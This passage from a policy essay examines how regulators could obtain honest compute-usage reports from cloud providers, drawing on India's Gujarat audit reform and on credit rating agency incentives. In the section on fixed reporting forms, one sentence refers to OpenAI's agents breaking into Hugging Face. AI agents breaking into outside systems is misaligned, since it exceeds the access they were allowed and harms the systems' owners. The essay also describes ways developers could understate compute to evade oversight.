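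The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it, and the estimate shrank by between a third and a half when the researchers capped extreme readings. They also tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. The reform made auditors more honest, but about 30% of factories filed no audit under either system.

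Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015, using software that leaves neither auditors nor officials any choice. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require someone to double-check the auditors' work. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since made random assignment a national rule. But it left the fees to later guidelines, and another part of the rules mentions audits assigned by a project's owner, so it's unclear how independent the auditors will be.

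### Rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings, while its rival Moody's charged the companies issuing the bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds during this period. After S&P started charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. They rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from a higher rating, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

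More recent evidence comes from loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's credit rating falls. Under one $2.25 billion loan, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but one from A to A- would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) found that agencies were less likely to downgrade clients when doing so would cost the clients more, though an impartial agency would ignore that cost. When the cost was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was about 25% lower. The effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. S&P and Moody's later paid large settlements to the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities and renewed their promises of impartiality, but the pattern in these loans didn't weaken.

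But changing who pays may not be enough. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. Presumably an agency's skill and resources matter too, and an independent auditor who doesn't understand AI clusters would be of little use to a regulator.

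Credit rating agencies had long defended themselves in court by arguing that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress made it easier for investors to sue them and for regulators to punish them. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang) found that ratings then became lower but not more accurate. The odds of a "false warning", meaning a risky rating for a bond that didn't default within a year, rose by 84%. That measure is crude, because most risky bonds survive any given year. The reaction of investors is better evidence. Bond prices fell by about 1.02% on average after a downgrade before the Act, but by only 0.65% afterward, so investors seem to have learned less from each downgrade.

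This resembles the "crying wolf" problem in banking. A credit rating agency could get into trouble for a rating that was too generous but not for one that was too harsh. Some of the harm fell on the companies being rated. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) estimates that companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies.

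The rating agencies also defeated one provision. It made them liable as experts if a bond's registration documents included their ratings, so they refused to let issuers include them. The market for bonds backed by assets such as loans froze, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) suspended the provision for that market. A boycott would cost neoclouds more, because they would lose the rent on any chips they withheld, whereas the agencies could keep selling ratings that were left out of the documents.

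The United States came close to trying something like the Gujarat reform. In 2010 the Senate voted 64–35 for a board that would assign rating agencies to financial products, HousingWire reported. The final law had the SEC study the idea first. According to the law firm Orrick, the SEC's 2012 report described an assignment system and two alternatives, and recommended a roundtable on them. The board was apparently never created.

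### Reporting facts instead of suspicions

A government can't copy the Gujarat reform directly, because it can't assign OpenAI a neocloud at random or pay OpenAI's rent from a central fund. CoreWeave will depend on its customers whatever the reporting rules are. But the rules could limit CoreWeave's role to supplying measurements, and have somebody who earns nothing from OpenAI check them and decide what they mean.

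The simplest reporting duty is a fixed record that every provider files automatically for every customer above a certain size. It might list the customer and its ultimate parent, the site, the type and number of chips, the dates, the chip-hours and the electricity used. CoreWeave wouldn't be accusing anyone by filing it, and OpenAI couldn't avoid it by moving to Oracle if Oracle had to file the same record. This greatly reduces what the neocloud stands to lose. The large losses in the earlier comparison of penalties and lost profits came from cutting off a customer, which this duty doesn't require.

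Such records wouldn't overwhelm a regulator either. If 200 providers each reported on ten customers every quarter, the regulator would receive 8,000 records a year, compared with the more than 26 million reports FinCEN receives.

However, a fixed form captures only what its designers thought to ask. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the numbers of chips and hours would have looked normal. A customer that knows the threshold can also stay just below it. Providers would therefore still need a way to report anything strange, in addition to the routine data.

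Gujarat has moved in this direction too, with devices that send live readings of factories' particle emissions to the regulator. J-PAL reports that factories with these devices cut emissions by 20% to 30% after joining a market for pollution permits. The comparison factories also had the devices, so this is evidence for the market more than for the devices, though the market needed trustworthy readings to work.

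### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald have the most concrete proposal for such reports, which they call compute provisioning audits. They designed it for export controls, in case the United States limits how much computing power foreign cloud companies may sell to certain customers.

1. The provider gathers its records of which clusters it allocated to each customer, along with bills and usage data. It adds power readings or measured utilization if it has them.
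2. It converts these into total FLOP with the formula described earlier, using a standard figure for utilization if it can't measure the real one.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and checks the total against the chip-hours it billed.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and the supporting records to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to an accredited auditor.

To limit the burden, the duty could cover only customers who use more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter, in countries where misuse is more likely.

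Despite the name, the provider performs all four steps itself, so the result is closer to a tax return than to an audit. The third step compares the provider's logs with its own bills, so a dishonest provider could leave a customer out of both. Someone else would have to check the result, and the system of accredited auditors doesn't exist yet.

Shipping records offer a more independent test. For a related scheme, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the bureau's software automatically compare exporters' customer checks with export filings. The software could also compare the chip-hours that neoclouds report with those filings. If the filings show that a neocloud in Malaysia received 50,000 chips but its reports account for only 42,000, the bureau can ask about the other 8,000. There may be an innocent explanation, because the filings record the chips that arrived over the years, not those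 in the building today. This test also wouldn't work for chips that never left the United States.

Reporting twice a year is too slow to stop a training run. In the earlier example, 20,000 H100s took 145 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. A run that began on January 1 would end in late May, before the first half-year report was due. Monthly reports would cost a little more, but a provider that sends monthly bills already has most of the data.

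The reports would also miss work on a developer's own machines. To detect runs split among providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a platform where providers share information, as American banks are allowed to do. Banks rarely do this, so it would probably be better for the regulator to add up the usage that providers report.

### Two reports on the same quarter

A regulator can learn more if the developer files its own report and the two don't match. Suppose a neocloud reports that it rented 20,000 H100s to a developer for a whole quarter of 92 days. It assumes 40% utilization and 16-bit numbers, and calculates

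20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.95 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

But the developer declares 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the same cluster. The missing 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP (rounded) is two and a half times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would help | A breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The chips ran at 24% utilization, not 40% | The developer's training logs, power readings | No |
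| 8,000 of the chips arrived late or broke down | Delivery and repair records | No |
| 8,000 chips answered users' questions, and the developer declared only training | Traffic to and from the internet, power readings | Not if the rule covers only training |
| The developer passed 8,000 chips on to another company | Contracts, login records | Perhaps |
| 8,000 chips trained a model that the developer left out | Power readings, training logs, staff interviews | Yes |

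The FLOP totals alone can't separate these explanations, because 20,000 chips at 24% utilization do the same amount of work as 12,000 chips at 40%. Chip-hours are more informative. The neocloud would report about 44.2 million chip-hours. If the developer reported the same number, the two would disagree only about utilization. If it reported 26.5 million, 8,000 chips would be missing from its report, and no assumption about utilization could explain that. Both reports should therefore include raw chip-hours.

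The developer knows which formula the neocloud uses, so it can match the neocloud's report while understating its compute. It could declare the same 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP even if the chips ran at 50% utilization with 8-bit numbers and performed about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well above California's threshold for developers. To catch this, the regulator would have to make the developer report its measured utilization and number format, and sometimes check them against the training logs.

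A regulator can compare a neocloud's reports with a developer's only if the developer files them, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A hidden developer files nothing, so the regulator would have only the neocloud's report. If that report listed a large customer with no matching declaration, the regulator would still have reason to inquire.

### Adding up the totals

If the regulator adds up the records by ultimate parent company, the neoclouds won't have to share information with one another, which avoids the competition-law problem that Egan and Heim raised. A customer could still evade this method by using unconnected shell companies.

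Resold capacity can be counted twice. If CoreWeave rents 20,000 chips to Microsoft, which rents them to OpenAI, both providers will report them and the regulator may count 40,000. Listing each site and the chips' serial numbers would fix this, as long as resellers know which machines they are selling.

The combined records would also be worth stealing, because they would show when each leading developer was adding computing power. The regulator could limit the damage from a leak by leaving detailed logs with the providers and collecting only the totals, but the totals are sensitive too.

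### Who should check the reports?

The Gujarat trial supports having the regulator assign auditors and pay them from a central fund. Providers could finance the fund through a charge on their computing capacity, so that no auditor's income would depend on pleasing a particular neocloud.

There are three reasons to expect worse results than in Gujarat. The first is that an auditor can't repeat the measurement. A factory emits similar smoke from one week to the next, so engineers could return and measure it again, but nobody can remeasure a training run that ended last month. The auditor would need readings that a meter recorded during the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that such equipment doesn't have to be impossible to tamper with, as long as tampering leaves traces. That is a more realistic standard for a power meter in someone else's data center.

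Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. Far fewer people could audit a cluster of 50,000 chips, and many of them will have worked for an AI company or own shares in one. The Indian rules bar auditors who have ever had a financial interest in the business they audit, and a rule that strict might leave hardly anyone to do AI audits. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. That would probably suit data centers, but it would also give the auditor and the neocloud more time to become friendly.

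Finally, a neocloud has more to gain from deceiving an inspector than a textile factory does. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald describe allegations that include staging dummy servers with fake serial-number stickers for an inspection. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. An auditor who only counts servers and reads labels could miss the fakes, so some machines would have to run a test program during the visit.

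### Protecting honest reports

The Stored Communications Act and CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI both make voluntary reports risky. A law could require the fixed record, create an exception to the Act, and protect providers from lawsuits over what they file. Without that protection, a neocloud's lawyers would tell it to disclose as little as possible.

The protection should have limits. The rating agencies' free-speech defense stopped most lawsuits before trial, even when the ratings were poor, and a hyperscaler could use a protected report to harm a developer it competes with. The law could protect honest mistakes in the required data but not statements that the provider knows are false. For suspicions, which are harder to prove or disprove, it could require the provider to attach the evidence.

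### Penalties and permission to operate

A fixed fine large enough to matter to CoreWeave would ruin a firm with one room of chips. The fine could instead be a share of what the customer pays. Suppose a provider that knowingly falsifies a quarterly record owes 10% of that customer's payments for the quarter. If OpenAI pays CoreWeave $4.48 billion a year, as assumed earlier, CoreWeave would owe $112 million for one false record about OpenAI. The provider that rents 1,000 H100s to the shell company would owe about $660,000 for a false record about that customer.

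Even a neocloud that gets 73% of its revenue from one customer, as Nscale did in 2025, would lose about 7% of a quarter's revenue, which would hurt but not necessarily bankrupt it. If auditors checked 20% of records, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and caught every false one they checked, CoreWeave's expected cost would be about $22 million per false record. That may be enough to keep routine data accurate, but it is far too little to make CoreWeave give up the contract.

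The fine should also apply to knowingly overstated figures. Otherwise providers will err on the side that carries no penalty, as the rating agencies did. A small reward for accuracy, such as a lower charge for the audit fund, might also help.

Withdrawing permission to operate is a stronger sanction, and it doesn't require the government to collect any money. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had the electricity or water cut off at about a tenth of the factories in the study. But few people outside a dye works notice when it closes. Shutting down CoreWeave would interrupt most of the leading model providers and everyone who relies on them, so CoreWeave might reasonably doubt that the government would do it, just as large banks doubt that they will lose their charters.

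A regulator could make the threat more believable by letting the provider continue existing services but barring it from adding chips or signing new large customers. This penalty would still be severe for a company that needs to grow to repay its debts. The United States could use export licenses in this way against foreign neoclouds, but it would need a new law to require American ones to get permission before expanding.

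### Small providers and large ones

Reporting costs take a larger share of revenue from small firms. If a yearly audit cost $100,000 per site, CoreWeave would pay $4.3 million for its 43 data centers, or less than 0.1% of its 2025 revenue. A firm with one site and $2 million in revenue would pay 5%. A charge based on capacity would spread the cost more fairly, but CoreWeave would then subsidize its smaller competitors' audits and would probably object.

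Exempting small providers would be cheaper, but developers trying to stay hidden would then know which providers to use. A compromise is to make every provider register, report its total number of chips, and file the full record only for customers who rent more than, say, 500 chips. Auditors could visit large sites every year and a random sample of small ones. Most small firms would then have little to file, and the regulator would finally have a list of providers.

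Cost evidence from elsewhere helps only a little. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water. Nobody can put a comparable value on a more accurate compute report, and Avellar and Grunewald judged the costs of their own proposals without formal modeling.

Rules can favor large companies in less obvious ways. Lengthy approval procedures protect firms that already have permission, and hyperscalers can assign whole departments to handling them. If the reports covered only rented chips, they would include nearly all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing but little of Google's and Meta's. The duty to report could instead fall on anyone who operates a large cluster, as it did under Biden's 2023 executive order. Google would then be reporting on itself, with no separate provider's record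 to check against, so its data centers would need the independent auditors most.
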